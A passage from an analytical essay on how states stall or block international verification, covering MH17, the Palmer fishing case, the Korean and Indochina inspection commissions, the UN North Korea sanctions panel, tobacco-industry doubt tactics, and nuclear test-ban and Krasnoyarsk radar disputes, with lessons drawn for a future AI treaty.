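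Almaz-Antey, the Russian state-owned company that designs and makes the Buk, produced a rival reconstruction. The Russian Federation (2023) submitted a version of it to the International Court of Justice in a case brought by Ukraine. The Dutch experts concluded that the missile met the aircraft roughly head-on, whereas Almaz-Antey concluded that it crossed the aircraft's path at an angle of between 62 and 74 degrees, most probably 72. Since the angle determines where the missile came from, this moves the launch to an area near Zaroshchenske that the Russian state news agency TASS describes as controlled by Ukraine.

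The company had a lot to offer in support of this. Its specialists had inspected the wreckage in the Netherlands, carried out two field experiments in 2015 and consulted the original test records of the warhead. They also cited a recording from a Russian air-traffic radar, which showed no object approaching MH17 from the direction of Pervomaiskyi. (A blank recording counts against a launch only if the radar would have picked up a missile, and Almaz-Antey reported on a flight test of the radar in 2019.)

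According to the document, if a Buk destroyed the aircraft, it came from the side, and so from near Zaroshchenske. If the missile came from the front, it can't have been a Buk. And the fragments don't allow anyone to identify the weapon for certain. Accepting any one of these conclusions leaves the field near Pervomaiskyi unproven as a Buk launch site. The third leaves the weapon unidentified, even though the same document traces two numbered missile parts to a particular Buk missile that entered service on 31 December 1986.

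Almaz-Antey's experts agreed with everyone else on much of the evidence. According to the Public Prosecution Service's *Closing speech day 2* (2021), they accepted that the damage to the aircraft was consistent with a Buk, and that bow-tie-shaped fragments occur in only one type of Buk warhead. Investigators had found such a fragment in the captain's body. The defense for one of the accused, relying on the company's research, objected that the fragment was too light, at 5.7 grams, to have come from a piece that originally weighed 8.1 grams. But when experts detonated a warhead as a test, some of the bow-tie pieces weighed only 2.5 grams afterward.

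In November 2022, the Dutch judges explained why the reconstruction had not persuaded them (District Court of The Hague, *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing*, 2022). They accepted that Almaz-Antey knew the weapon, but they did not regard its representative as an independent expert. Their reasons were that the Russian state owned the company, that the company was under sanctions over MH17, and that the Russian authorities had repeatedly presented evidence that turned out to be forged or showed clear signs of tampering.

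The court didn't reject the findings for that reason alone. It also asked whether other experts could follow and reproduce the method. Specialists from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the Belgian Royal Military Academy agreed that the reconstruction's methods and principles were not transparent, and the court gave it no weight. The defense had also submitted reports from an American agency. These repeated Almaz-Antey's conclusions without any investigation of their own, so they were not a separate dissent, and the court was equally unimpressed by them.

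This approach avoids having to prove intent, which is rarely possible. The judges never had to decide whether the company's engineers believed their own calculation. They also had plenty of evidence that didn't depend on simulations, including photographs of a smoke trail, satellite images of the field, intercepted phone calls and an eyewitness who saw the launch. A council with only two rival models to compare would find the choice much harder.

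Russia has never accepted the result. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held it responsible for the downing of MH17 and for the further suffering its denials and obstruction of the investigations had caused the families, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025). The council of the UN's civil aviation agency also found Russia responsible. Russia challenged that decision at the International Court of Justice, and its foreign ministry called the decision politically motivated and legally unfounded, as RuNews24.ru's *Россия дала бой Совету ИКАО* (2026) reports. In November 2026, more than twelve years after the crash, Russia was promising to use the case to expose the bias of the investigators and courts that had blamed it, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

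### The position of the Palmer

Russia's dissent over a fishing vessel was technically much simpler, and it worked. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) regulates fishing around Antarctica and keeps a list of vessels that have fished illegally. Adding a vessel to the list requires the agreement of every member, including Russia.

On 19 January 2020 a New Zealand patrol aircraft photographed the Russian vessel Palmer in part of the Ross Sea region closed to fishing. The ship's own tracking data put it nearly 800 nautical miles away. According to CCAMLR's *Report of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Commission* (2020), New Zealand said the ship had been moving slowly over a productive fishing ground with fishing equipment deployed. New Zealand concluded that the Palmer had falsified its position data and its notices of entry and exit, and proposed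 the ship for the list.

Russia answered that the tracking data was right. According to the Palmer's entry in CCAMLR's vessel records, its tracker is in a sealed box and runs software, installed by a Russian state monitoring center, that codes the data automatically and prevents anyone from typing in positions by hand. This gives some protection against a dishonest crew, but it is less reassuring to a country that suspects the Russian state.

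Russia also said that scientific observers' reports confirmed the ship's position and that an inspection in Busan, South Korea, had found no evidence that the ship broke the tracking rules. It said that independent technical experts had examined the ship thoroughly and that New Zealand had left specific questions unanswered. It also said that someone had altered the data attached to New Zealand's photographs on 20 January, the day after the flight, in a way that an automatic transfer from camera to computer couldn't explain. Dialogue Earth's *Controversy over Russian vessel in Antarctica reveals CCAMLR shortcomings* reports that Vasily Sokolov, the head of the Russian delegation, called the complaint a calculated response to Russia's opposition to marine protected areas.

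Russia disputed the rules as well as the facts. It argued that aerial patrols did not fit the commission's inspection system, and that what New Zealand described did not meet that system's definition of fishing. China gave the first point some support. It thanked New Zealand but noted that the commission had detailed rules for inspections at sea and in port, and none for surveillance from the air. The European Union replied that the patrols fully complied with the existing rules. Russia also wanted "neutral evidence", according to Dialogue Earth, and said that photographs taken by the accuser could not be neutral.

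An accuser's photographs deserve checking. New Zealand responded that its cameras embed the time and position automatically and that it had sent Russia the full-resolution images. Russia was much less forthcoming with its own evidence. It said it had supplied verifiable tracking data, but many members kept asking for that data, along with the catch records and the observers' reports. The European Union acknowledged that Russia had called the ship into port and inspected the tracker, but supported the listing because Russia still hadn't shared the data.

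Part of Russia's account also seems inconsistent with the dates. Russia said the Palmer left the area after New Zealand's information arrived on 4 February. New Zealand pointed out that the ship had given notice of leaving on 23 January and was in Fiji on 5 February. An association of legal toothfish fishing companies offered to help compare the track Russia reported with ice conditions and sightings from other ships.

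Russia was free to reject all of this, and the commission needed its agreement, so the Palmer stayed off the list. At the same meeting, the commission listed the Nika, a Panamanian-flagged vessel, because Panama itself had recommended it. According to Dialogue Earth, Russia also had leverage beyond this one vote because it could have blocked the opening of fisheries near the Ross Sea for everyone.

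At that meeting, Russia also used a broad definition of a violation for Australia's ships after insisting on a narrow one for its own. Two Australian vessels had fished with one international observer on board instead of the required two, which Australia blamed on the pandemic. Russia argued that this was illegal fishing and invited the commission to consider listing both ships. Several members objected that the breach was serious but did not count as illegal fishing, because the ships had kept to their licenses and Australia had reported the matter itself. The cases differ, above all because Australia admitted what had happened.

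A year later the two sides were still arguing about the photographs. CCAMLR's *Report of the Standing Committee on Implementation and Compliance (SCIC)* (2021) records that Russia asked for the originals with their raw data and New Zealand replied that it had already provided them. Russia had still not supplied the tracking, catch and observer data that other members wanted. According to the Delegation of New Zealand's *Summary of information regarding the activities of the Russian-flagged fishing vessel Palmer*, the members had agreed in 2020 to set up a group to exchange information on the case, but nobody set it up. ASOC (2022), a coalition of environmental groups that observes the meetings, noted that the commission did not receive an official report on the Palmer in 2021 either. The United States warned that, unless the members resolved the matter, scientists might have to exclude the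 ship's data from their estimates of the fish stocks.

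## Blocking from inside an inspection body

Russia used its own vote to protect the Palmer. A state that chooses some of the inspectors can get much the same protection without voting. The armistice that halted the Korean War in July 1953 let each side choose half the inspectors.

### Two neutrals for each side

The Korean armistice barred both sides from reinforcing their armies. They could rotate troops and replace worn-out aircraft, armor and weapons one for one, but only through five ports of entry in the North and five in the South. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission of four senior officers was to monitor compliance. The United Nations Command, the American-led force that had fought for South Korea, nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The text, reproduced in USC US-China Institute's *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration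 of the South Korean State* (1953), defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had taken no part in the war. All four countries met that definition, although Poland and Czechoslovakia were Soviet satellites.

The commission had two members from each side's list, so neither pair could pass a decision alone. Its twenty inspection teams had the same balance. Jonsson (2006) reports in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* that James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, later complained that the commission had no referee.

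The armistice let the senior officer of either side request an inspection wherever someone had reported a violation, and the commission was to investigate without delay. But the officer could dispatch observer teams himself only inside the demilitarized zone, a strip four kilometers wide. Outside the zone, where smuggled military aircraft would presumably be kept, only the commission could send a team.

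The rules on reports had a similar weakness. Each team was to report as a whole, and anything its members wrote separately counted as "information only". The reports went to the Military Armistice Commission, a joint body with five officers from each side. The commission couldn't take final action on a report until the four neutrals had evaluated it, and they had no deadline.

### The inquiry at Uiju airfield

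On 12 October 1953 the UN Command asked the commission to send a mobile team to Uiju airfield, near the Chinese border. The Command had intelligence that North Korea had secretly brought in jet fighters in transport containers after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how anyone could have moved aircraft that way and refused to send a team. They argued that one side was entitled to reject an inspection, which Jonsson calls a clear violation of the armistice.

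The commission held several meetings at the Command's request while the airfield went uninspected. The Polish and Czechoslovak members also complained that the request contained a formal mistake, but the original wording showed that it did not.

When the team finally went, it inspected the airfield but not the surrounding area, and it found no containers of aircraft. There were apparently fighters at the base, though, so the question became when they had arrived. The Swiss member asked the base commander for the aviation logbook, which might have answered it, but the commander refused at once. The Czechoslovak members then proposed a joint report saying that the fighters had been there during the war. Sweden and Switzerland would not agree, and the Military Armistice Commission received no report.

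The northern side only had to keep the four members from agreeing that the fighters were illegal, and never had to show that they were legal. Delay also helped, because containers can be moved or burned while the members argue about a request. Selwyn Lloyd, a British minister, told Parliament the following April that investigations took a great deal of time and that by then it was not always possible to find out the truth (Hansard, 1954).

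Jonsson's account of Uiju relies on Swedish, Swiss and UN Command sources, and a Polish version would probably read differently. In August 1953 the northern side had also asked for a team to investigate whether the UN Command was obstructing North Korean Red Cross delegates at three prison camps in the South. The four members couldn't agree on the outcome of that investigation either, so they submitted no joint report.

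In February 1954 the Swedish member lost patience and asked whether the commission should send teams to the North only when North Korea admitted a violation. If so, he said, the paragraph on special inspections might as well be removed from the armistice.

### Restrictions on both sides and the end of inspections

Routine inspections in the North were not much better. According to a Swiss colonel whom Jonsson cites, inspectors had to announce checks two hours ahead and never saw original documents. They checked about four trains a week at the town of Manpo, and the cargo always matched North Korea's declaration exactly. At Sinuiju, the head of the Swedish delegation found many boxes of apples at one railway station and scrap metal at another. Only four of the ten mobile teams went into action in 1953.

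The South began with a better record. Inspections took place there, and a Swedish military textbook says the southern side reported quickly and "probably fairly". But the head of the Swedish delegation found the UN Command notoriously careless with its reports on weapons. From April 1954 the South imposed restrictions like those in the North. Inspectors saw no original documents and had to apply before checking troop rotations. Around the end of that year, the South Korean police chief encouraged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave, saying he couldn't guarantee their safety.

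The American scholar Fred Iklé wrote that the commission was "worse than useless" from the American point of view, because it did nothing about North Korea's rearmament while inhibiting the American response. A deadlocked inspection body does more damage to the side that is keeping its promises. How well the Americans were keeping theirs is less clear, since they were bringing in their own weapons and equipment under a defense treaty with South Korea.

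By early 1955 the UN Command wanted to dissolve the commission. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of the Army to the Commander in Chief* (1955) shows that the Defense Department agreed, while the State Department thought it legally and politically unwise to act without consulting the fifteen other governments that had fought in the war. Washington also asked the Command for a documented case against the North that it could make public. Jonsson notes that American officials readily agreed that Poland and Czechoslovakia were hostile but found violations of the armistice harder to prove, as one would expect when the commission that should have collected the proof couldn't get into the places that mattered.

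The Command finally acted alone on 31 May 1956, when General Robert Gard announced that it was suspending the inspection rules in the South. He blamed northern violations and the Polish and Czechoslovak members. He pointed out that the North had filed 162 reports on incoming weapons, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the Command had filed 1,969. He also falsely claimed that the Command had cooperated fully. The commission pulled its teams out of the ports on both sides in June, less than three years after the armistice.

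The armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement, so the Command broke it by stopping the inspections. A year later the Command also suspended the ban on new weapons, shortly after Washington announced that it would bring atomic warheads to South Korea. The South Korean scholar Kim Bo-Young argues that the Command ended the inspections to prepare for such weapons. The North had in fact obstructed the inspections, which also gave the Command a convenient excuse to end them.

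### A third member in Indochina

The commissions that supervised the ceasefires in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia from 1954 had three members each. Canada came from the Western alliance, Poland from the communist bloc, and India, which chaired, from the neutral countries. Major decisions required unanimity, as the historian Brendan Kelly explains in his introduction to *Supervising a Peace that Never Was*, edited by Lansdowne, Etheridge and Calvert (2023). Majority voting among the three members would have made deadlock less likely.

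The commission in Vietnam worked reasonably well in its first year, when both the French and the communist-led Viet Minh wanted it to. It helped them exchange prisoners and hand over Hanoi and Haiphong, and some 800,000 civilians moved from north to south. After that, the Polish members delayed investigations of North Vietnam and pressed every complaint against the South. Canadian diplomats who served with them had trouble recalling a single Polish vote against the North. Kelly, whose evidence is mainly Canadian, reports that Canada did censure the South.

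Many complaints went nowhere. James Taylor, a Canadian diplomat who served in Hanoi in 1955 and 1956, recalls in the same volume that the North filed thousands of claims about people arrested in the South for having fought on the communist side. Few people in the North dared to complain. When a case came up there, the authorities would say the prisoner was in jail for arson, and the commission had no way to pursue it. A count of complaints would have made the South look far worse than the North, partly because the South's critics were freer to speak.

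India's vote gave the Canadians less help than they had hoped. Kelly says they saw the Indian chair as too ready to compromise when the facts justified a tougher line against the North. In 1962 Canada and India agreed on a special report, with Poland dissenting. It concluded that North Vietnam had sent men and arms to attack the South, and that the South's military arrangements with the United States amounted in practice to an alliance, which the ceasefire forbade. In 1963 the two completed a legal report on northern subversion, but India refused to agree to release it for the next two years. In 1965, when India and Poland reported on American air raids, Canada attached a minority statement arguing that the raids had to be seen in the context of the northern campaign.

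Dissenting members in Indochina could sometimes get their views published, which the Swiss did not manage at Uiju. But Kelly writes that the 1962 report made no difference on the ground, and the commission had no power to enforce anything.

Canada considered leaving the commission in the mid-1960s, but neither the Americans nor the two Vietnams wanted it to go, since its departure would have drawn attention to how badly the peace had broken down. When the Paris accords of January 1973 created a successor, Canada asked for freedom of movement and for a permanent political authority that would receive reports from the new commission and from its individual members. North Vietnam opposed an effective commission, and the United States, which wanted its troops out, didn't push for one.

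The new commission consisted of Canada, Indonesia, Poland and Hungary, again with a unanimity rule. Canada joined for sixty days at first. Its commissioner, Michel Gauvin, adopted what he called an "open mouth policy" of saying publicly when the Poles and Hungarians prevented investigations of the North. He needed no one's consent to tell outsiders about the obstruction, but doing so couldn't open any sites to inspection. Canada extended its stay once, announced that it would leave if nothing improved, and withdrew on 31 July 1973.

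Kelly calls this commission as bad as the old one, if not worse. Turcotte and MacFarlane (2025), in *Between Frustration and Success*, judge it a partial success because it helped Canada's ally, the United States. It investigated alleged violations and supervised prisoner exchanges. By the end of March, most American prisoners were free and the last combat troops were about to leave. Both judgments can be right, because the commission was useful for the parts of the agreement that both sides wanted to carry out but failed as a check on a party that wanted to keep fighting.

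### The troika

The Soviet Union turned this kind of membership into a general principle. In 1961 it was negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States and Britain, and it had already agreed that a single impartial administrator should run the control system. On 21 March it proposed a three-member council instead, with one member each from the Soviet Union, the Western powers and the uncommitted countries. Under this plan, which became known as the troika, the council could act only if all three members agreed, according to the American memorandum in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State*.

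The Soviets argued that no administrator is neutral. Time traced this argument to the Congo crisis of the previous year, in which UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had outmaneuvered them. Semyon Tsarapkin, their negotiator on the test ban, said they would never again be "caught with a neutral".

American diplomats were at first unsure of the Soviets' motives. A State Department telegram from Geneva that March listed several possible ones, including that the Soviets had no firm plan and merely felt uncomfortable accepting a single administrator for the test ban while attacking the single head of the UN. The April memorandum, however, concluded that the Soviets intended to avoid a prompt agreement and that their council would in effect nullify independent verification.

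The Soviet premise that there are "no neutral men" had some merit. Every administrator comes from some country, and Korea had shown that the label "neutral" guaranteed little. In 1962 the Harvard Crimson suggested that President Kennedy answer the claim by listing reputable American scientists willing to carry out inspections, but Americans were unlikely to reassure Moscow.

But the premise supports having a Soviet member, which is a much smaller demand than a Soviet veto. Under majority rule, one member that always dissents does limited damage, as the earlier example of three verifiers showed. Moscow could reply that a majority rule wouldn't protect it if the uncommitted member secretly leaned West. That is a fair worry, and an innocent Soviet Union would have had it too.

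### The UN panel on North Korea

In 2009 the UN Security Council set up a panel of experts to investigate violations of its sanctions on North Korea. The experts' contracts required them to be impartial, but the panel always included one expert from each of the Council's five permanent members, and one each from Japan and South Korea (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024, *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*). China and Russia therefore each had an expert on the panel, although they were two of the countries that investigators had most reason to examine.

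The panel could publish only what all its experts agreed on. Its reports then went to a committee of all fifteen Council members, which also worked by consensus, and the Council had to renew the panel's mandate regularly. China and Russia could therefore stop an inconvenient report in the panel or in the committee, or end the panel by vetoing its renewal.

China used the first two options early. The 2010 report took six months to come out because of Chinese reluctance, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK* (2011). In May 2011 the panel reported that North Korea and Iran had shared banned missile technology through a third country, which diplomats identified as China. The Chinese expert refused to sign the report (Space Daily, *China downplays UN nuclear report*, 2011). In a press report excerpted by China Digital Times, an unnamed diplomat blamed pressure from Beijing, though nobody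 appears to have proved this.

The refusal held up the report for days, and then the text leaked. China's foreign ministry responded that the document didn't represent the position of the Council or its committee, which was true largely because China had not agreed to it. China told the other Council members that it needed more time to analyze the report. According to NCNK's *UN Panel of Experts DPRK 2011 Report* (2011), the committee never published it because its members disagreed.

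Accusers can use the same rule. In 2018 the United States blocked a report by the panel rather than accept a diluted version, claiming that Russia had pressured the experts into altering a section on Russian violations (Security Council Report, *November 2018 Monthly Forecast*, 2018). Russia's ambassador replied that the panel had ignored his country's view and that Russia had insisted on having it reflected (Euronews, 2018).

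Eric Penton-Voak, a British expert who coordinated the panel until April 2023, said in Daum's *China, Russia obstruct North Korea sanctions reporting* that two colleagues consistently misused the consensus principle and often gave "no justification" for their objections. He added in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) that governments had become less willing to share intelligence because the Chinese and Russian experts kept the best of it out of the reports. Blocking thus also reduced the evidence available for later cases. A former senior member said in Swissinfo's *Russian veto points to 'grim future' for North Korea sanctions enforcement* that the panel's latest report barely mentioned China.

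The panel was still useful. It delivered twenty reports in fifteen years, the last 615 pages long. According to Penton-Voak, the sanctions committee had not acted on any of the panel's recommendations for enforcing the sanctions since 2017. But banks and insurers didn't need a UN vote to act, and they used the names of ships and companies in the reports to cut off people who were evading sanctions.

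On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted in favor and China abstained. The Russian ambassador said the experts relied on biased information, newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. Penton-Voak concedes that the panel relied on Western information, but says the panel checked it and repeatedly asked Russia and China for their own, which neither provided.

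Russia also had a more direct interest, because it was importing North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine and the panel had begun to report on the trade. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid getting caught. Davenport (2024) notes in *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* that the panel closed on 30 April, although the sanctions stayed in force.

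### Monitoring without the suspects

Eleven governments set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), in October 2024, according to the statement reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026). Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and five European countries. China and Russia aren't members, so they can't remove anything from its reports.

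MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 20,000 and 70,000 North Korean laborers work in China and between 15,000 and 30,000 in Russia, in breach of UN sanctions. It accuses the Russian government of using a special visa scheme to disguise laborers as students. The team warned 35 countries before publication and printed replies that contained new, substantive information.

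The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) lacks the UN panel's standing. A former expert interviewed in 38 North's *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea* (2024) had argued that any body outside the UN would lack the necessary credibility, legal authority and impartiality. Aaron Arnold, another former member, expected many countries to doubt the new team's legitimacy too (RUSI's *Former UN Expert Group*, 2024). North Korea dismissed it as a "ghost group" backed by Washington (Hou, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*, 2026).

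This criticism has some merit. The team draws on its own governments' information and on open sources, and nobody inside it has a motive to challenge a weak claim against China. Its highest estimate for workers in China is more than three times its lowest, which leaves a lot of room for challenge. Asking the accused for comment helps, but a hostile colleague with access to the evidence would be a better test, provided he couldn't suppress the report.

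The team's members can act on what they find, but stopping the sanctioned trade is harder. In October 2026 they and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korean cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). A Seoul-based rights group said in June that North Korea's sanctioned coal exports had rebounded in the absence of UN oversight, using a shipping network that runs through China and Russia (AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026).

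### Starting an inquiry and publishing the result

A small change to the Korean armistice would have put inspectors at Uiju sooner. If the UN Command's senior officer could have dispatched a mobile team outside the demilitarized zone, as he could dispatch observers inside it, the refusal and the argument over wording would not have mattered. An accuser could have used this power to harass the other side with weekly inspections, but the armistice already barred either side from calling on more than half the mobile teams at once. The draft superintelligence agreement also caps challenge inspections, so its consensus requirement mostly protects parties with something to hide.

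Even if a team had reached the airfield, the commander could still have withheld the logbook. To deal with that, the Swiss and Swedes needed the right to publish their own report with official standing. They could then have written that there were fighters at the base and that the commander had refused to show when the fighters arrived. The Czechoslovak members would have had to publish their reasons for saying that the aircraft dated from the war, and others could have checked those reasons. The UN panel came close to this in 2021, when its Chinese expert put dissenting footnotes in a report. Green and colleagues call that highly unusual, but it was a much better way to disagree than refusing to sign, because readers got both the findings and the objections.

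Penton-Voak suggests that experts should also step aside from investigations involving their own countries. That would have removed the Chinese expert from the Chinese part of the 2011 case, but it would not have helped at Uiju, where Poland and Czechoslovakia were protecting an ally. An AI agreement between two blocs would have the same problem if each could nominate friendly countries, or verifiers built by those countries.

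Separate reports also help only if someone can act on them. Even if the Swiss and Swedes had published theirs, the Military Armistice Commission would still have had to wait for an evaluation from all four neutrals, and then its ten officers, five from each side, would have had to agree.

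## Demanding more proof and more talks

A state with no vote on a finding and no inspectors of its own can still delay it by disputing the evidence. Suppose a monitoring body reports what looks like a forbidden training run at a data center. The government can object that power records have never counted as proof and demand a higher standard. It can attribute the power use to weather modeling, a claim that takes weeks to check. It can accuse the other side of a secret run of its own, or propose that experts from both countries meet to clear up the misunderstanding.

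An innocent government might do any of this too, because power records may be weak evidence and the data center may really be modeling the weather. But answering these replies takes much more work than making them. If a government offers five explanations one after another and each takes six weeks to test, it gains thirty weeks, or about seven months. That is as long as the lead Finke says the United States has over China.

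In a 1961 essay on the proposed nuclear test ban, Fred Iklé, the critic of the Korean armistice commission, urged governments to study how a violator might escape the penalty after detection as well as how it might avoid detection. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, adds that other countries must find it more convenient to argue with Washington about its evidence than to join in punishing anyone. They have also had honest reasons for doubt. The Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but presented the case so poorly that many allies stopped trusting American evidence.

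### What the tobacco companies wrote down

Cigarette makers spent decades disputing the medical evidence against smoking, and their reasons appear in their own papers. In 1954 the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies set up a research committee with John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm. Hill had convinced them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The committee's money would help amplify the scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease.

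In a 1969 document excerpted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" and described doubt as a means of establishing a controversy. In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's lobbying group, called the industry's defense over the previous twenty years a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*. The strategy also included calling for objective research as the only way to settle the question, according to the US government's 1999 complaint against the companies, which SourceWatch quotes. By 1972 Panzer thought the public was no longer persuaded by what he described as variations on the theme that "the case is not proved", as quoted in SourceWatch's *Fred Panzer*.

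Without the memo, a call for more research would look like exactly what a responsible company should do.

The industry also tried to raise the standard of proof. When studies linked second-hand smoke to disease, it campaigned for a rule that scientists should disregard any relative risk below two, meaning any exposure that didn't at least double the chance of illness. *The Science for Profit Model* puts the relative risks from second-hand smoke at about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease. If 100 out of every 1,000 unexposed people developed heart disease, a relative risk of 1.3 would mean that 130 out of every 1,000 exposed people did, and under the rule governments would have been expected to ignore the extra 30 cases.

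Caution about small risks is defensible, because people who live with smokers may also differ in diet or income. A better study could take those differences into account, but the industry's rule would have excluded that study too, since it would only have measured the same small risk more precisely. When no evidence could meet a standard even if the charge were true, the demand for more evidence is very likely a stalling tactic.

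Companies used consultation in a similar way. A 1989 planning document written for a large British-based tobacco company shows that the industry knew its voluntary agreements on labels and marketing didn't work. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes how the industry promoted them anyway to head off binding rules and keep its access to governments.

Proof of the companies' intent became public only forty years after they set up their research committee. Someone leaked a few thousand documents in 1994, and millions more followed in 1998 under a settlement between the industry and the attorneys general of 46 states, according to *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016). The US Surgeon General had issued a report on the hazards of smoking in 1964 without this proof, based on the medical evidence.

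No attorney general can extract such files from a foreign defense ministry, so treaty disputes seldom come with papers like Panzer's.

### Three inspections or seven

In the test-ban talks where the Soviets had proposed their troika, the Americans wanted more proof. By early 1963, one of the main differences was the number of on-site inspections to allow each year. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three, and Washington was asking for seven. The two sides needed inspections because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but the Soviets had reason to fear that inspectors would spy.

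The American demand for seven inspections a year instead of three had a real technical effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that seismographs record 20 ambiguous events a year, three of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose which ones to visit at random. Three inspections would catch at least one test in 40% of years, and seven would do so in 75%. Over three years the chances rise to 79% and 98%. But the calculation doesn't show whether a 79% chance of exposure is enough to deter a cheat or reassure a president. Daley considers both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

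Skeptics also argued that a country could hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. A bomb that explodes in a tight hole crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure drops before it reaches the walls, so the rock shakes much less and the test resembles a far smaller explosion. Seismologists might not notice it, or might lose it among thousands of minor tremors. More inspections help only if inspectors know where to go, so this was an objection to seven inspections almost as much as to three.

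The physics was right, but the practical threat was harder to estimate because a cheat would have had to find suitable rock, dig an enormous hole unnoticed, contain the radioactive gases and avoid leaving other traces. According to Daley, opponents of a ban assumed the cheat would manage all this and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to refuse. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what the cheat would risk if caught.

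Some American officials seem to have raised doubts out of honest caution and others to obstruct a ban, using the same facts. In 1963, an official who wanted a ban could sincerely worry about cavities, and one who wanted to keep testing could raise the same worry without inventing anything. The Americans did not cause the deadlock alone, since Khrushchev could have accepted seven inspections. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which suited anyone on either side who hoped to continue them.

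The two groups would have responded differently if asked how small a test the system had to catch, how often, and whether they would support the ban if it did. Someone with an honest doubt could have given a figure, even a demanding one, and stuck to it. An opponent of any ban would have had to keep changing the figure or claim that no figure was low enough.

### Doubts about monitoring AI

Daley expects the same argument over AI. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Opponents could ask how large a secret run the monitors must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. They could also ask how to count a run that a company spreads over several sites, or whether better algorithms have made the size limit meaningless. These are good questions, though some of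 the people asking them would be proposing what Daley calls "killer amendments", conditions that look like engineering requirements but are meant to defeat the agreement. He argues that the advantage lies with whoever can present every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is impossible.

He also describes a cycle in which each side's doubts could increase the other's. Besides showing compliance, a series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power in a crisis. A government that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves the other side less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents on that other side can cite the missing data to demand more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily break the cycle, because AI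 tools that detect more violations in the same data can also extract more secrets from it.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter post written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) draws a similar lesson from nuclear arms control, where technology limited strong verification but the main obstacles were political. On this view, good verification means not planning around the worst case. That is hard to do when the worst case is a rival with superintelligence. A government could reasonably demand more certainty about AI than it had about underground nuclear tests, and somebody who wanted no agreement at all could use that demand as a pretext.

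Daley proposes that the parties test specific doubts together, under assumptions they agree on beforehand, so that opponents can't restart the same controversy whenever a deal is close. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and trying out ideas that later went into the verification system of the 1996 test-ban treaty. That work took two decades, and Daley concedes that AI needs something much faster.

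### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American intelligence discovered an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new radars for early warning of a missile attack only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because one inland might help guide a nationwide missile defense. Such radars take five to seven years to build, so building one would give early notice that a country was preparing such a defense. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*).

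A few months later the United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body where the two countries could discuss compliance but not rule on it. The Soviet delegates replied that the radar would track objects in space. The treaty didn't restrict space-tracking radars. During the negotiations the United States had asked for the right to approve them, and then only for advance notice, but the Soviet Union had refused both. The delegates added that nobody could judge the radar before it began to operate. If the Americans had accepted this, the Soviets could have finished the radar before arguing about it.

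The Soviet position changed several times over the next six years.

| Date | What the Soviets said or offered |
|---|---|
| Late 1983 | The radar is for tracking objects in space, and nobody can judge it until it operates |
| October 1985 | They will stop building it if the United States stops work on radars in Greenland and Britain |
| May 1988 | They will dismantle its equipment if both sides promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty |
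| September 1988 | They will turn the site into an international center for peaceful space research |
| September 1989 | They will dismantle the radar without conditions |
| October 1989 | The radar was a "clear violation" |

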